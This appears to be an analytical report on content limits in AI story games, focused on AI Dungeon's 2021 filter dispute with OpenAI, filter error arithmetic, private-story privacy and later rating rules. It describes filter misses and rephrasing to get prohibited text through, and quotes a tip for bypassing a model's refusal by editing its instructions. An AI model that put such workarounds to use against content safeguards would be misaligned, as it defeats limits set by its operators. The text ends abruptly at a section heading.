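# Content limits for language models in commercial interactive fiction and story games

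## How a story game built on a language model works, and who can limit its content

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text how to continue the text it is given. In a story game built on one, the player types in ordinary words what a character does or says, and the model writes what happens next. AI Dungeon, which the American company Latitude released in 2019, was the first such game to reach a wide public. The studio that makes and sells the game often pays a vendor such as OpenAI for access to a model over the internet instead of owning one. The vendor's usage policy, which is part of the contract, states what the studio may use the model to produce.

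The game generates its text during play, so nobody can read it before the game goes on sale. Valve's *Content Survey*, a form that developers fill in before they can sell on the PC game store Steam, separates pre-generated content, which developers make with AI tools before release, from live-generated content, which the game makes with AI during play. A limit on romance, sex or violence in live-generated text has to cover sentences that have not been written yet. The same problem arises with companion apps, whose main use is a continuing conversation with one AI character, often a romantic one. People use both kinds of product for erotic role-play, sexual fiction that a user and a model write in turns, so a dispute over one tends to extend to the other.

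### One turn of play

When a player of AI Dungeon types "ask the apprentice to dance", the game has to send the model the story's context along with those words, because the model retains nothing from earlier turns. Latitude's *What goes into the Context sent to the AI?* lists the parts in order. Instructions come first, as a system prompt. In most games the studio writes these standing instructions, but in AI Dungeon players can write them too. Then come the plot essentials (facts that should always be present), story cards (notes on people and places, sent only when their trigger words turn up in play), a running summary, older memories that resemble the current scene, the recent story word for word, an author's note about where the writing should go, the player's last action, and any text that a script adds.

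All of this must fit in the context, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and Latitude pays more for each answer as the context grows. Latitude measures length in tokens, pieces of words that average about three quarters of an English word. The instructions and other required pieces may fill up to 70% of the space. Roughly half of the rest goes to the recent story, a quarter to story cards and a quarter to memories. With a context of 4,000 tokens and 1,000 tokens of required text (both figures invented), the model would receive about 1,500 tokens of recent story, or some 1,100 words. If the story gave the apprentice's age as fifteen an hour ago, and no card, summary or memory repeats it, neither the model nor a filter that reads the same text has access to that fact.

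AI Dungeon can also trim the instructions to save space. When the required pieces don't all fit, it keeps the last action and the script text whole, then adds the author's note, the plot essentials, the instructions and the summary, in that order, trimming whatever is too long. A content limit that appears only in the instructions could lose its last lines if the plot essentials are long.

The model then writes its continuation. Before the player sees it, the game sends the text to Hive, an outside company whose software scores it for safety, and compares the score with a threshold the player has chosen. Latitude's *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon* likens the three available thresholds to the film ratings PG, PG-13 and R, with the mildest as the default. If the text fails the check, the player gets a different continuation or an error message.

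Some newer designs put a program with fixed rules between the player and the story. In *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* (2026), a typed command is a proposal, and a manager program decides which operations change the game world. Latitude's newer platform has a similar engine, which tracks health, money, places and relationships outside the model, according to the company's press release, Latitude's *Voyage Launches the First AI-Native RPG Platform, Signaling the Future of Gaming*. Such a program could store the apprentice's age as a number and refuse a romance because of it, even if the story mentioned the age long before, but the model could still describe the dance badly.

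### The scripted alternative

Heart's Choice, a label of the American publisher Choice of Games, sells interactive romance novels, branching stories in which the reader advances by picking from a fixed menu rather than typing freely. A long one has far more text than any single reader will see, but all of it exists before release, so an editor can read it. In *We Don't Use AI*, Choice of Games promises to review everything authors submit and bars text from language models.

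Rating boards developed around games whose content is written in advance. A content rating gives the youngest age a game is meant for. For a boxed game, the North American board, the ESRB, starts from a questionnaire and a video. ESRB's *Ratings Process* explains that the video must include the most extreme content, even material players can't access if it bears on the rating, and that at least three trained raters watch it. Raters may also read the script, according to *This Game Is Not Yet Rated*, an older Game Developer interview with the board. For download-only games, the questionnaire alone determines the rating. A studio whose model writes the dialogue can film a typical play session, but it has no script to submit and doesn't know what its most extreme scene will be.

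A studio can describe how its system works. In *AI NPCs, Player Prompts & Platform Liability* (2026), a note on computer-run characters, the law firm Fenwick tells studios that generating content live moves their legal risk from reviewing content to designing the system, and that blaming the model is generally no defence.

### Where a studio can set a limit

The choice of model determines many of a game's content limits before design work starts. A vendor's model is trained to refuse some requests, and the vendor sometimes adds its own filter. Scene One, a company that makes an app for novelists, states in its *Content Filter Policy for AI Writing Assistant* that its supplier filters customers' input and that all AI processing of a passage stops if the filter flags it. The company expects this to affect romance and erotica authors most. A studio can instead download an open-weight model and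 run it without the vendor's service, which removes the outside filter and leaves the studio to build every limit itself.

Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on chosen text, changes what the model tends to write. In AI Dungeon, for example, the model treats words in square brackets as directions about the story because, according to Latitude's *What is Author's Note?*, writers commonly used brackets that way in the stories it was trained on. A studio could similarly train a model to end love scenes before they become explicit. But training only makes an outcome more or less likely, and a player can still type an explicit sentence for the model to continue.

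The system prompt is the easiest control to change, since a studio can rewrite it in minutes. It can also draw distinctions that a word list cannot, such as allowing a fistfight but not torture. But models follow it less closely as the story grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, perhaps because the instructions had become a shrinking part of what the models read. Later work found the same decline across several kinds of model. Repeating the instructions helps. In *DIAL* (2026), a test of ways to control how strongly a model follows an instruction, the setup that worked best over many turns restated the instruction in each one. AI Dungeon resends its instructions every turn, but it puts them before the whole story. For this reason, Latitude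 places the author's note near the end.

A filter is a word list or a second model that checks text and blocks some of it. An input filter checks what the player types. *About F$%*ing Time!*, by Niantic Spatial, the studio behind the virtual-pet game Peridot, describes the studio's own bad filter. Its list held over 2,000 words, and a list that includes "strip" also blocks "stripes". Players hated these false positives, which are permitted texts blocked by mistake, and new forms of abuse still got through. The studio then had a language model answer true or false for each text. The model recognised about 60% of the old list and correctly judged 85% of the mistakes that players had collected. The 60% figure is hard to interpret because the old list was too broad.

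Input filters can miss harmless words that lead a model into a prohibited scene. Output filters check the model's text, so they can catch prohibited content whatever its cause. The filters' typical errors are a particular problem for fiction. In the error analysis of *GLiGuard* (2026), a moderation model, the main false positives were harmless texts containing alarming words, which are common in murder mysteries. The main misses included harmful requests inside elaborate fictional stories, and everything in a story game is part of a fictional story.

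Many games also show text as the model produces it, so players may read harmful text before a filter stops it. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a filter that checks each sentence as it arrives. The filter interrupted 95% of harmful answers, usually within a sentence or two. Its threshold was chosen for early interception, and a setting that flagged less harmless text would also catch less harmful text.

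Latitude's *How does content moderation work?* explains that AI Dungeon generates several continuations for each input and, if the filter blocks one, shows the player another. The player may therefore never notice a false positive. However, this method doesn't detect prohibited content itself, and it can give such content more chances to pass the filter. Suppose a player requests prohibited content and the game generates three continuations that all contain it. If the filter misses one such continuation in twenty (an invented rate) and its errors are independent, at least one of the three will pass about 14% of the time. The errors won't be fully independent, so the true figure would be between 5% and 14%.

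Fixed menus prevent players from typing their own requests, including obscene ones. In *GenQuest* (2025), a text adventure for language learners, a model writes the story and the player selects an action at each decision point. The model can still write an unsuitable paragraph unprompted, and the player loses free typing, which is why many people play.

Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age, such as asking for a birthday, checking an identity document or estimating age statistically. It sorts players by age but does not change the game's text. A child can lie about a birthday, and a studio that checks an adult's identity still does not know what that adult will read.

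Many story games also let players publish scenarios, the opening situations from which others play. Latitude has an AI rate each AI Dungeon scenario as Everyone, Teen, Mature or Unrated before publication, with human review on request. The *Content Rating Guide* for Isekai Zero, another story game, allows an 18+ tier but rejects scenarios in which the plot is just a pretext for explicit material. Such reviews can catch a bad premise or cover picture, but not what happens during play. Latitude's *Voyage Community Guidelines* state that a world's rating does not limit what can happen in play.

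### The arithmetic of a filter

Filters make most of their mistakes on innocent text simply because there is so much of it. Take a game with 1,000,000 turns a day, of which 0.1% are prohibited. All the figures in this example are invented. The filter catches 95% of the 1,000 prohibited turns, which makes 950 correct flags and 50 misses. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 turns, which makes 9,990 false positives. Of 10,940 flags, about 91% are mistakes. In general, with $\pi$ for the prohibited share of turns, the share of flags that are correct is

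$$\frac{\pi \times \text{catch rate}}{\pi \times \text{catch rate} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-positive rate}}$$

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies this formula to detectors of AI-made images and gets a similar result. If 1% of images were AI-made, nearly nine in ten alerts from one combined detector would be false.

A player who takes a hundred turns in an evening would get about one false positive. That is tolerable if the game quietly generates another response, but much less so if the flag suspends the account or sends the story to an employee to read. At a minute per flag, employees would need 182 hours to review each day of play.

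The studio can demand a higher score before the filter blocks anything. False positives fall, and misses rise:

| False-positive rate | Catch rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Missed | Flags that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 950 | 9,990 | 50 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 800 | 999 | 200 | 56% |
| 0.01% | 50% | 500 | 100 | 500 | 17% |

The best row depends on how much harm a miss does. Moving from the top row to the middle one produces 8,991 fewer false positives but lets through 150 more prohibited turns, so the top row is better only if one miss does at least as much harm as 60 false positives. Almost any studio would say that it does for sexual content involving children, but hardly any would say so for swearing. This is a reason to set separate thresholds for different kinds of content.

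*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured the same trade-off on real moderation models. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. GPT-4.1 mini, which had the fewest false alarms of the general-purpose models, still flagged 5.7% of benign items and missed a quarter of the harmful ones. These rates are far worse than the invented 1%, but half the test items were harmful by design, and some of the benign ones were meant to provoke false alarms. Most turns in a game are ordinary actions, such as opening a door, and should be misclassified less often.

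A larger share of the filter's flags are correct if the prohibited content is popular. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) classified 573,453 English conversations with ChatGPT, held through a free research site in 2023 and 2024. About 34% asked for fiction, and 27% of those were sexually explicit. The site needed no account, which may have drawn people who wanted to test limits, so a story game's share could well be lower. But if 27% of turns were explicit and a studio banned them all, the 95% filter would flag 256,500 turns correctly and 7,300 wrongly. Fewer than 3% of flags would be mistakes, but the studio would be refusing about a quarter of its players' requests.

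### Who can punish the studio

The vendor can cut off a studio's access to the model. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) warn that breaking the rules may mean losing access, and its *Services Agreement* forbids business customers from letting their own users break them, so what a player types can put the studio in breach. A studio that already has an open-weight model on its own machines avoids this sanction but still faces the others.

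A store can remove the game from sale. Valve reviews games before release and investigates customer reports afterwards. Card networks can stop payments, and they have little need to deal with the studio because a store that lost card payments would lose them for every game it sells. Valve's *Onboarding* rules therefore bar content that may violate the standards of payment processors, card networks and banks. 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games* describes the processors as currently the ultimate arbiter of such content online.

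A rating board can raise a game's age rating, and ESRB can do this promptly after release for a downloaded game. The state can fine or prosecute the studio. All of these bodies mostly judge a game by what the studio declares, what a tester happens to provoke, or what a player posts, because only the studio and its suppliers handle the text as it is generated.

Players can leave or post bad reviews. Losing one player costs a studio little, but heavy users may account for much of its business. In the conversations that Gupta and colleagues studied, 2% of the people who asked for fiction accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. A filter that annoys those few users could cost a studio more than one would expect from the filter's share of wrong flags.

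## AI Dungeon, OpenAI and the player protest of 2021

AI Dungeon lost the goodwill of many players within a few days in April 2021, after Latitude hurriedly built a filter to satisfy OpenAI. The filter was meant to stop sexual content involving minors. The players whom journalists quoted objected to its mistakes, to the bans and to Latitude's staff reading private stories, but few objected to its purpose.

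### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

In December 2019, Nick Walton, a co-founder of Latitude, released AI Dungeon, a game built on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-2. Players ran it on Google's computers through a free service for researchers. Walton told Game Developer that the game downloaded the 5-gigabyte model each time someone played, and that the bandwidth charges passed $20,000 within days. According to Utah Business, 100,000 people played in the first week, and six weeks later the game had over a million players. OpenAI could not see what players wrote because the text never passed through its machines.

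The game produced sexual content from the start. Some players sought it out, while others complained that the model generated it unprompted, for instance when they mounted a dragon to travel. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that Walton acknowledged the problem on Reddit within days of the launch and promised a filter. In the game's early months, players also posted warnings that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Walton's post came well before the arrival of GPT-3, which is when Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* says the problem began.

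Latitude's first controls were crude. A "safe mode" hid continuations containing certain words, and some players found that it improved the erotica, because the text that got through used more euphemism. In 2020 players noticed the game replacing every instance of the word "rape" with "respect", an experiment Latitude soon dropped.

In July 2020 Latitude gave paying players a much stronger model called Dragon, based on OpenAI's GPT-3. Walton's announcement, *Dragon Model Upgrade*, describes several weeks of work with OpenAI, including fine-tuning on AI Dungeon data. GPT-3 was available only as a paid service, so the stories now went through OpenAI, which could monitor them and cut off the game's access to the model.

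At first OpenAI made little use of this power. It required most customers to run its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but it exempted Latitude for about nine months. It also promoted AI Dungeon in its own marketing. As late as February 2021, Walton told Utah Business that Latitude did not intend to police players' stories and preferred to help people avoid content they didn't want to see.

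### OpenAI's demand

OpenAI says a new monitoring system revealed in April 2021 that some players were typing words that led the game to generate sexual content involving children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. "Content moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, but not this one," OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a statement to Wired.

Latitude's 2023 retrospective, *OpenAI and Filters*, gives a different account of how this began. It says that Latitude learned early in 2021 that players were publishing such stories and raised the issue with OpenAI, which then changed its policy to prohibit them. Both accounts could be partly true, since Latitude would have come across published stories while OpenAI's monitoring also covered private ones. But a 2021 Utah Business article describes OpenAI raising content that already broke its terms. The prohibition wasn't new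 to Latitude either, because a spokesperson told Wired that staff had previously banned players for the same thing. Each company had a reason to present itself as the one that acted first, and I would not put much weight on either company's order of events.

The deadline was new, though. Latitude says OpenAI made it choose between building its own filters in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which also excluded sex and the fantasy violence common in adventure games. A game in which players fight goblins could hardly have worked with OpenAI's filters. Latitude was buying its models from OpenAI alone, and it describes the risk of a shutdown as real. It partly moved to running its own models that August, but a company of 20 employees presumably couldn't have replaced GPT-3 in a few days.

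Latitude built its own filter, but by early May it also had to use OpenAI's filtering technology, an OpenAI spokesperson told Wired.

### The filter of 26 April

Latitude switched its filter on without telling anyone on 26 April 2021. Players began to see the message "The AI doesn't know what to say" in the middle of their stories, and concluded that it appeared in stories involving minors or bestiality. In a blog post the next day, Latitude defined the prohibited category as sexual or suggestive content involving minors, including fantasy content and characters who only appear to be minors, and promised that consensual adult content, violence and profanity would still be allowed. The definition that Utah Business quotes does not mention bestiality, so if the players were right, the filter already blocked more than Latitude had announced.

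In the best-known false positive, the phrase "8-year-old laptop" set off a warning. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reported others. The filter flagged one player's story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle right after the player used the word "fuck". In the same player's story about a mother, the game would not mention her children, even when she hugged them goodbye before work. Walton told Vice that these flags were errors. Players also posted screenshots of text that the filter should have caught but didn't.

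Latitude later described the filter as simple and poorly executed. Aurora, a player who wrote a long critique of the company called *AuroraPurgatio* in May 2021, said the filter used regular expressions, which are search patterns that match sequences of characters. A pattern that looks for a low number before "year-old" matches descriptions of laptops as well as children.

It's hard to say how often the filter was wrong, because players post screenshots of absurd flags and not of the hundreds of turns that passed normally. Screen Rant (2021) tried the game some weeks later and judged that the system mostly worked and that false flags seemed to be the exception. But a leaked data set contains 3.9 million player inputs from four days in April, so even one wrong flag per thousand inputs would have meant almost 1,000 false positives a day.

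### Bans and human readers

The first version of the system also banned accounts automatically, based on a filter that Latitude was still testing. Latitude admits that the system banned some players by mistake but doesn't say how many.

Latitude then disclosed that employees were reading flagged stories, including private ones. It explained on its Discord chat server, where much of the community met, that a moderator would stop reading if a flag looked wrong but might go through the player's other stories if it looked right. Walton assured Vice that people looked only at the "very few cases" that broke the terms of service. That can't be quite right, because moderators had to open a story to find out that its flag was wrong, so they also read stories by some players who had broken no rule.

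Latitude has given two explanations for reading players' stories. In April 2021 it said that it reviewed flagged text to improve its detection model, enforce its policies and comply with the law. In the 2023 retrospective it says that it had to moderate stories by hand to remain compliant with OpenAI. The later explanation rests on Latitude's word alone and is convenient for a company that had since changed its main supplier, but it isn't implausible. Latitude also says that OpenAI had to approve all its public communications at the time, which might explain why it didn't tell players about such a requirement in April.

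Players objected mainly on privacy grounds. Many accepted that Latitude should police published stories but regarded unpublished ones as something like a diary. One player, who went by Mimi and claimed to have written over a million words with the game's help, told Wired that the community felt betrayed. Another, CabbieCat, had used AI Dungeon to work through experiences of childhood sexual assault, and told Vice that the change felt like discovering a hidden camera in the bedroom. CabbieCat also doubted that the new rules were meant to protect victims. A pattern-matching filter would certainly struggle to tell a survivor's writing from the stories that OpenAI wanted to stop, and a moderator reading quickly might too.

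This distinction between private and published text did not help the players with OpenAI, because OpenAI's model generates the text whether or not anyone publishes it. It was a stronger argument against Latitude, because Walton had said two months earlier that the company didn't intend to police stories, and players had written a great deal on that understanding.

Protesting players set out to lower the game's ratings. Its score on Google Play, once as high as 4.8 out of 5, had fallen to 2.6 and was still dropping when Utah Business published its account. The campaign made the score a poor measure of how well the game worked, but anyone looking for the game in the store would have seen it. The volunteer moderators of an unofficial Discord server temporarily closed it so they could sleep. Some players announced that they had cancelled their subscriptions, and thousands joined the Discord server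 of NovelAI, a competitor that had not yet released anything. I know of no figure for the revenue Latitude lost. Three weeks after its first blog post, the company had still not answered the complaints, which probably made the situation worse.

### How many stories were sexual

On 28 April, during the protest, a security researcher known as AetherDevSecOps published an estimate of how much of the play was sexual. The researcher had found a flaw that let anyone read every private adventure in the game. According to the full write-up, which survives in Symmetrical Data Security's *AI Dungeon Public Disclosure Vulnerability Report* (2021), upvoting a story by its number made the server return the story's text. The numbers ran in sequence, so a program could count upwards and collect about 1,000 stories a minute. Latitude's *2021 API Vulnerability* confirms the access, says that nobody else exploited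 the flaw as far as the company knows, and concedes that Latitude took too long to tell its players.

The researcher collected the adventures that players had created from 15 to 18 April, a Thursday to a Sunday, some 343,000 in all. The analysis left out:

- multiplayer games and copied adventures
- the opening scenario of each story, so that popular scenarios would not skew the result
- everything after a user's fifth adventure
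- all text that the model had written

That left 188,000 adventures. The researcher then searched the players' inputs with two word lists. A single match on the first list, of words used only in a sexual sense, marked the whole adventure as explicit. A match on the second list, of words with both sexual and nonsexual senses, marked it only as "NSFW" (not safe for work). By this method, 31.4% of adventures were explicit and 46.3% were NSFW, including all the explicit ones.

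The researcher called both figures lower bounds because the lists were not exhaustive. That is reasonable for the first figure but not the second, because an ambiguous word can flag an innocent story. One match is enough to flag a story, so small errors add up. The average adventure had about 21 player inputs. If the second list wrongly matched 1% of innocent inputs (a hypothetical rate) and the errors were independent, it would flag 19% of innocent adventures of that length. The researcher reported no error rate and had rightly deleted the stories, so nobody could check. Vice nevertheless reported that roughly half of the game's content was porn, which is more than the data support.

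The figures also count adventures rather than people, so they don't support the researcher's claim that almost half of the user base was involved in NSFW stories. If two players each wrote five explicit adventures and eight players each wrote one clean adventure, 10 of the 18 adventures (56%) would be explicit, but only 20% of the players would have written them.

I think the 31% is roughly believable. It is close to the 27% that Gupta and colleagues later found among requests for fiction in ChatGPT conversations, although they used a different method and unit. Latitude declined to give Wired a figure.

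More importantly for the dispute, the estimate does not separate stories involving minors, the prohibited category, from those involving only adults. Neither OpenAI nor Latitude gave a number for that category in the statements that Wired and Vice reported, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had found a handful of players or thousands. The estimate does show how sensitive the private stories were. Perhaps a third of adventures were explicit, so many of the stories that staff opened because of a mistaken flag would have been legal adult erotica that the writers had never meant anyone to see.

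### Latitude's own training text

In May 2021 players found that Latitude had trained its model on the kind of material it was now banning them for. Latitude had fine-tuned the 2019 game's model on a file of 93 interactive stories that it had picked by hand from the web. Walton confirmed on Twitter on 7 December 2019 that this was the training data and removed the file from the company's public code repository the next day, but the file remained in the repository's history. Aurora recovered the file, searched it and reported finding the kind of content that Latitude's filter now blocked.

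The file belonged to the GPT-2 game, so Aurora also had to show that it still affected the GPT-3 models of 2021. Aurora typed in the names of unusual characters from the file, and the game gave them the same roles they had in the original stories. The characters also turned up so often in ordinary play that they had become a running joke among players. This is decent evidence that the newer models had been exposed to the stories, but it doesn't prove that Latitude had trained them on that file. GPT-3 might have learned the stories from text on the web, or Latitude's later fine-tuning on "AI Dungeon data" might have included adventures in which the older model had used the same characters.

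Latitude later admitted in its retrospective that its fine-tuning text contained unsafe data, which community members had discovered, and that it should have screened the text better. It says it removed the data and trained a new model. The new model still produced prohibited content, and Latitude says it then found unsafe data in OpenAI's base model too. Aurora had called Latitude's fine-tuning the primary source of the problem. If removing the unsafe data didn't fix the model, that claim looks too strong, and OpenAI shares the blame.

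Latitude acknowledges that it sometimes banned players for content they had not written. The game resends the recent story on every turn, so a filter that scans all of it can flag a prohibited sentence that the model wrote. An anonymous commenter on Techdirt's case study described players being banned for submitting the model's own text back to it. Reporters had also seen how readily the model produced sexual content. When the Utah Business journalist switched off safe mode and played a princess setting out to rescue her kingdom, the story soon became extremely graphic.

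I think these bans were avoidable. AetherDevSecOps could leave out the model's text because Latitude's records distinguished it from the players' inputs. Latitude could have used the same records to check who had written a sentence before banning anyone, though some cases would have been unclear because players can edit the model's text.

### The leak through a labelling contractor

On 27 May 2021 Latitude learned that someone had posted around 100 clippings from AI Dungeon stories on the message board 4chan. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a company called Taskup, which Latitude had never used. OpenAI told Latitude that it had been sending text to a labelling vendor, a firm whose workers read and tag samples used to train a filter. The vendor was using Taskup, and a single Taskup contractor had posted the clippings. The contractor had been labelling text to help OpenAI detect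 sexual content involving children.

While players were protesting against Latitude's employees reading their stories, people several companies removed from Latitude were reading them too. According to Latitude, OpenAI shared the data without Latitude's knowledge or permission. Latitude does not say whether its contract with OpenAI allowed this, and this report has OpenAI's side only through Latitude.

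The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify one player. Latitude collected no personal details except email addresses, but it believes the player may have typed real names and places into a story. Nobody published the information, and OpenAI stopped sending samples to the vendor.

Latitude was again slow to tell its players. It blames its lawyers at the time, who advised it to finish reporting to European data protection authorities first. It also blames OpenAI, which took longer to approve the announcement than Latitude wanted. If that is accurate, OpenAI could delay a studio's warning to its customers about a leak from OpenAI's own supply chain.

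The leak made the players' privacy argument much stronger. In April, a critic could have answered that having a few employees check flagged stories was a small loss of privacy, justified by the need to stop sexual content involving children. By June, someone paid to label players' text had published it. The labelling was part of an effort to build a better filter, because accurate filters need examples that people have read and labelled.

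### The settlement of August 2021

In mid-August Latitude announced a new arrangement with OpenAI. Until then, a player whose input triggered OpenAI's filter could not continue. Under the new arrangement, the game sent such input to Latitude's own models instead of GPT-3. This kept GPT-3 from writing text that OpenAI objected to and let the player continue the story under Latitude's narrower rules.

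The change mainly made false positives less disruptive to players. The filter might still mistake a laptop for a child, but the player would now get a reply from another model instead of a refusal. Latitude also expected fewer incorrect flags. It warned that the diverted requests would be slower, and a reply from a different model might well have read differently from the rest of the story. Sexual content involving minors remained prohibited, but enforcement for diverted requests now depended on Latitude.

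Latitude stopped manually reviewing stories in the same month, saying it agreed with players that the practice invaded their privacy. The rerouting did not fully resolve the privacy problem, because OpenAI's filter decided which requests to divert, so players' text presumably still reached OpenAI first.

On the day the filter appeared, a Discord user called Wolfe wrote that almost everyone might accept a ban on underage content, but that Latitude would go on to expand its enforcement arbitrarily. The company had promised not to, and its own policy continued to allow adult content. But in its August post, Latitude described the filters that had been stopping players as broader than its content policies. Wolfe was therefore right in practice for part of that summer, although the expansion came from OpenAI and Latitude negotiated a way around it.

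Latitude later replaced OpenAI as its main supplier. It now tells players, in *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?*, that its staff do not read unpublished stories without permission. When Latitude later released AI Dungeon on Steam, some players were still bringing up the moderators who had read their stories, according to TechRaptor's *AI Dungeon Steam Release Prompts Community Backlash*.

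## The rules AI Dungeon and NovelAI adopted after 2021

After players protested in 2021, Latitude stopped policing what they did in private and applied its content rules only to what they published. Some frustrated players built a competitor, NovelAI, which runs its own copies of models and stores stories in a form its staff cannot read.

### The Walls Approach

In 2022, the year after it stopped reading private stories, Latitude published a policy called the Walls Approach, which restricts the model instead of punishing the player. Latitude promises no flags, suspensions or bans for anything in unpublished single-player stories. It tries to stop the model from writing one category of text, content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. Since a blocked sentence doesn't lead to a ban, it no longer matters, as it did in 2021, whether the player or the model wrote it.

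Because the game replaces a blocked answer with another candidate, players never see many of the filter's mistakes. Latitude doesn't say how many candidates the game generates. Suppose there are three, and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of innocent answers (both figures are invented). If the mistakes were independent, the filter would block all three in one turn out of a million, and someone who played 100 turns every evening would see a false refusal about once in 27 years.

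The three answers aren't independent, though, because they all continue the same scene, and the words that a filter wrongly flags are often in the scene itself. In the 2021 story about a mother, almost any natural continuation would have mentioned her children. Generating more answers helps when the filter wrongly flags a phrase in one of them, but does little when it wrongly flags the story's whole subject.

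When no candidate passes, the player sees a message. Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* says that the filter isn't always accurate. Players who think it has made a mistake can press a button that sends the story anonymously for review and lets them continue.

That button seems to conflict with Latitude's other promises. Latitude says elsewhere that humans never review cases in which the model hits the barrier, and that staff read players' inputs only with permission, for support or as feedback. The company may count pressing the button as permission, but a player who only wants to continue the story may not think of it that way. Removing the account name also does not make a story anonymous if the player has typed real names into it, as Latitude believes one player had in the text that leaked in 2021.

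Latitude wrote in 2023 that players now rarely have issues with its filters, but gave no figures. Its evidence on prohibited text that the filters miss must be weaker still, because the stories reviewers receive through the button come from players complaining of a wrong block. Latitude can find false positives in these stories, but can learn almost nothing from them about what got through. Someone who deliberately seeks prohibited text can also keep rephrasing the request without risking their account. Latitude has evidently accepted these drawbacks to avoid reading private play.

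Some refusals in AI Dungeon come from the language model rather than Latitude's filter. The model occasionally writes something like "I'm sorry, but I can't continue" into the story itself. Latitude attributes this to "censored training data" and suggests trying again or, if that fails, adding a line such as "You are a writing assistant" to the instructions. What players can do in private play therefore still depends partly on who trained the model. Latitude has reduced that dependence by using several suppliers, and soon after the dispute it rebuilt Griffin, one of its models, on the open-weight model GPT-J.

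### Four ratings for published scenarios

Anything a player publishes falls under a much longer set of rules. Latitude's *AI Dungeon Community Guidelines* cover scenarios, finished adventures, cover images, comments and usernames. An AI tool suggests a rating, the creator chooses one, and moderators can change and lock it. If a scenario opens with a choice of paths, every path takes the highest rating among them.

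| Rating | Intended audience | Romance it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | All ages | Innocent crushes, simple courtship, a first dance, a fairy-tale kiss |
| Teen | 13 and over | Dating, flirting, affection suitable for a public place, jealousy and ordinary quarrels |
| Mature | 17 and over | Implied sex, brief sexual content that isn't the main focus, infidelity, open relationships, pursuit of several people at once |
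| Unrated | 18 and over, or not yet rated | Sex between consenting adults as the main focus, including fetishes |

Latitude considers unequal power between lovers at every rating level. Suppose Ada and Tom, both in their thirties, repair clocks in the same shop. If they are equals and share one sweet dance, the scenario can be rated Everyone.

If Ada and Tom flirt over the town clock, the scenario is rated Teen, because mild flirtation gives any scenario at least that rating. Ada can be slightly senior to Tom at this level, as long as she doesn't exploit her seniority.

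If Ada owned the shop and could dismiss Tom, the scenario would be Mature even if they never kissed, because Latitude puts significant differences in authority in that category. Latitude also expects the story to acknowledge the ethical difficulty, for example by having the couple talk about it or wait until Tom has found another job.

If the scenario is mainly about sex, both characters are willing, and their roles as boss and employee are part of the attraction, it is Unrated. If Tom sleeps with Ada because she will otherwise dismiss him, Latitude classes the sex as non-consensual, and nobody may publish the scenario at any rating. These two versions could contain equally explicit scenes, but Latitude treats them differently because only the first is consensual. The story has to show consent clearly, because Latitude doesn't let authors assume it.

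Other changes can make a story unpublishable without moving it through the intermediate ratings. If Ada and Tom are step-siblings, even the mild Teen version is unpublishable, because the incest rule covers flirting and romance as well as sex and treats step-relations like blood relations. A love potion makes any sexual scene unpublishable, since Latitude counts magical influence as a loss of consent. If the story is set in a high school, the Teen version can still be published, but sexual content is ruled out. Writing "all characters are 18+" at the top changes nothing if the setting implies otherwise.

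Some triggers are single words. Any mention of a succubus, a seductive demon from folklore, makes a scenario at least Mature. Any use of "NSFW" makes it Unrated, the rating for explicit material. Read literally, that rule covers even an author's promise of "no NSFW scenes". In November 2025 Latitude added "ecchi", a Japanese label for mildly erotic comics and animation, to the words that trigger Mature. Rules like these are easy for a program to apply, but they will produce some of the same errors as the word patterns of 2021. A wrong label does far less harm than a wrong ban, though, and an author can ask for human review.

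Latitude has also lengthened its list of sexual content that users can't publish. An earlier version of Latitude's *Community Guidelines* listed content involving people under 18, necrophilia, bestiality and sexual violence. The current list adds incest and spells out many forms of non-consent, from hypnosis to a boss's threats. The expansion that Wolfe predicted in 2021 has happened for published scenarios, but the written rule for private play still has only one category.

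Latitude can delete comments, block a scenario or suspend a creator's right to publish. It still bans people entirely, but only if they evade a restriction or break the rules egregiously or often.

### What the ratings don't control

A rating limits only what players publish, so a player can open the Teen version of Ada and Tom and steer the story into a sexual affair within a few turns if their settings allow it.

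Those account settings apply to every scenario. On Safe, the default, Latitude aims to prevent sexual, hateful and violent text. Moderate limits some of it, and Mature removes every limit except the one on sexual content involving minors. Players must confirm that they are 18 or older to choose Mature. A player who opens an Unrated scenario on Safe should therefore get a tamer story than its author intended.

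A separate filter, set to Teen by default, controls which scenarios appear when a player browses or searches. Latitude says it kept the filter apart from the safety setting because some players like to write explicit stories but would rather not see other people's.

The present settings replaced an older Safe Mode. Some players ran into uncomfortable scenes even with Safe Mode on, and Latitude admitted that it had not handled the problem well. It then hired Hive, the outside company that scores the model's text. *Moderation & Safety*, a lesson on the course site DeepLearning.AI, instead says that AI Dungeon's three settings correspond to custom policies for Llama Guard, an open-weight safety model. Latitude may have used both, at different times or for different models. With a scoring service, the studio mainly decides how high a score to tolerate, whereas Llama Guard lets the studio define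 the forbidden categories itself. That should make it easier to permit a sword fight while forbidding torture.

The rules treat the same text very differently depending on whether it is published. A player can't publish the version in which Ada threatens Tom's job, but can play it privately with the setting on Mature without breaking any rule. If the player later publishes that adventure, the guidelines apply again.

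### Voyage rates the whole world

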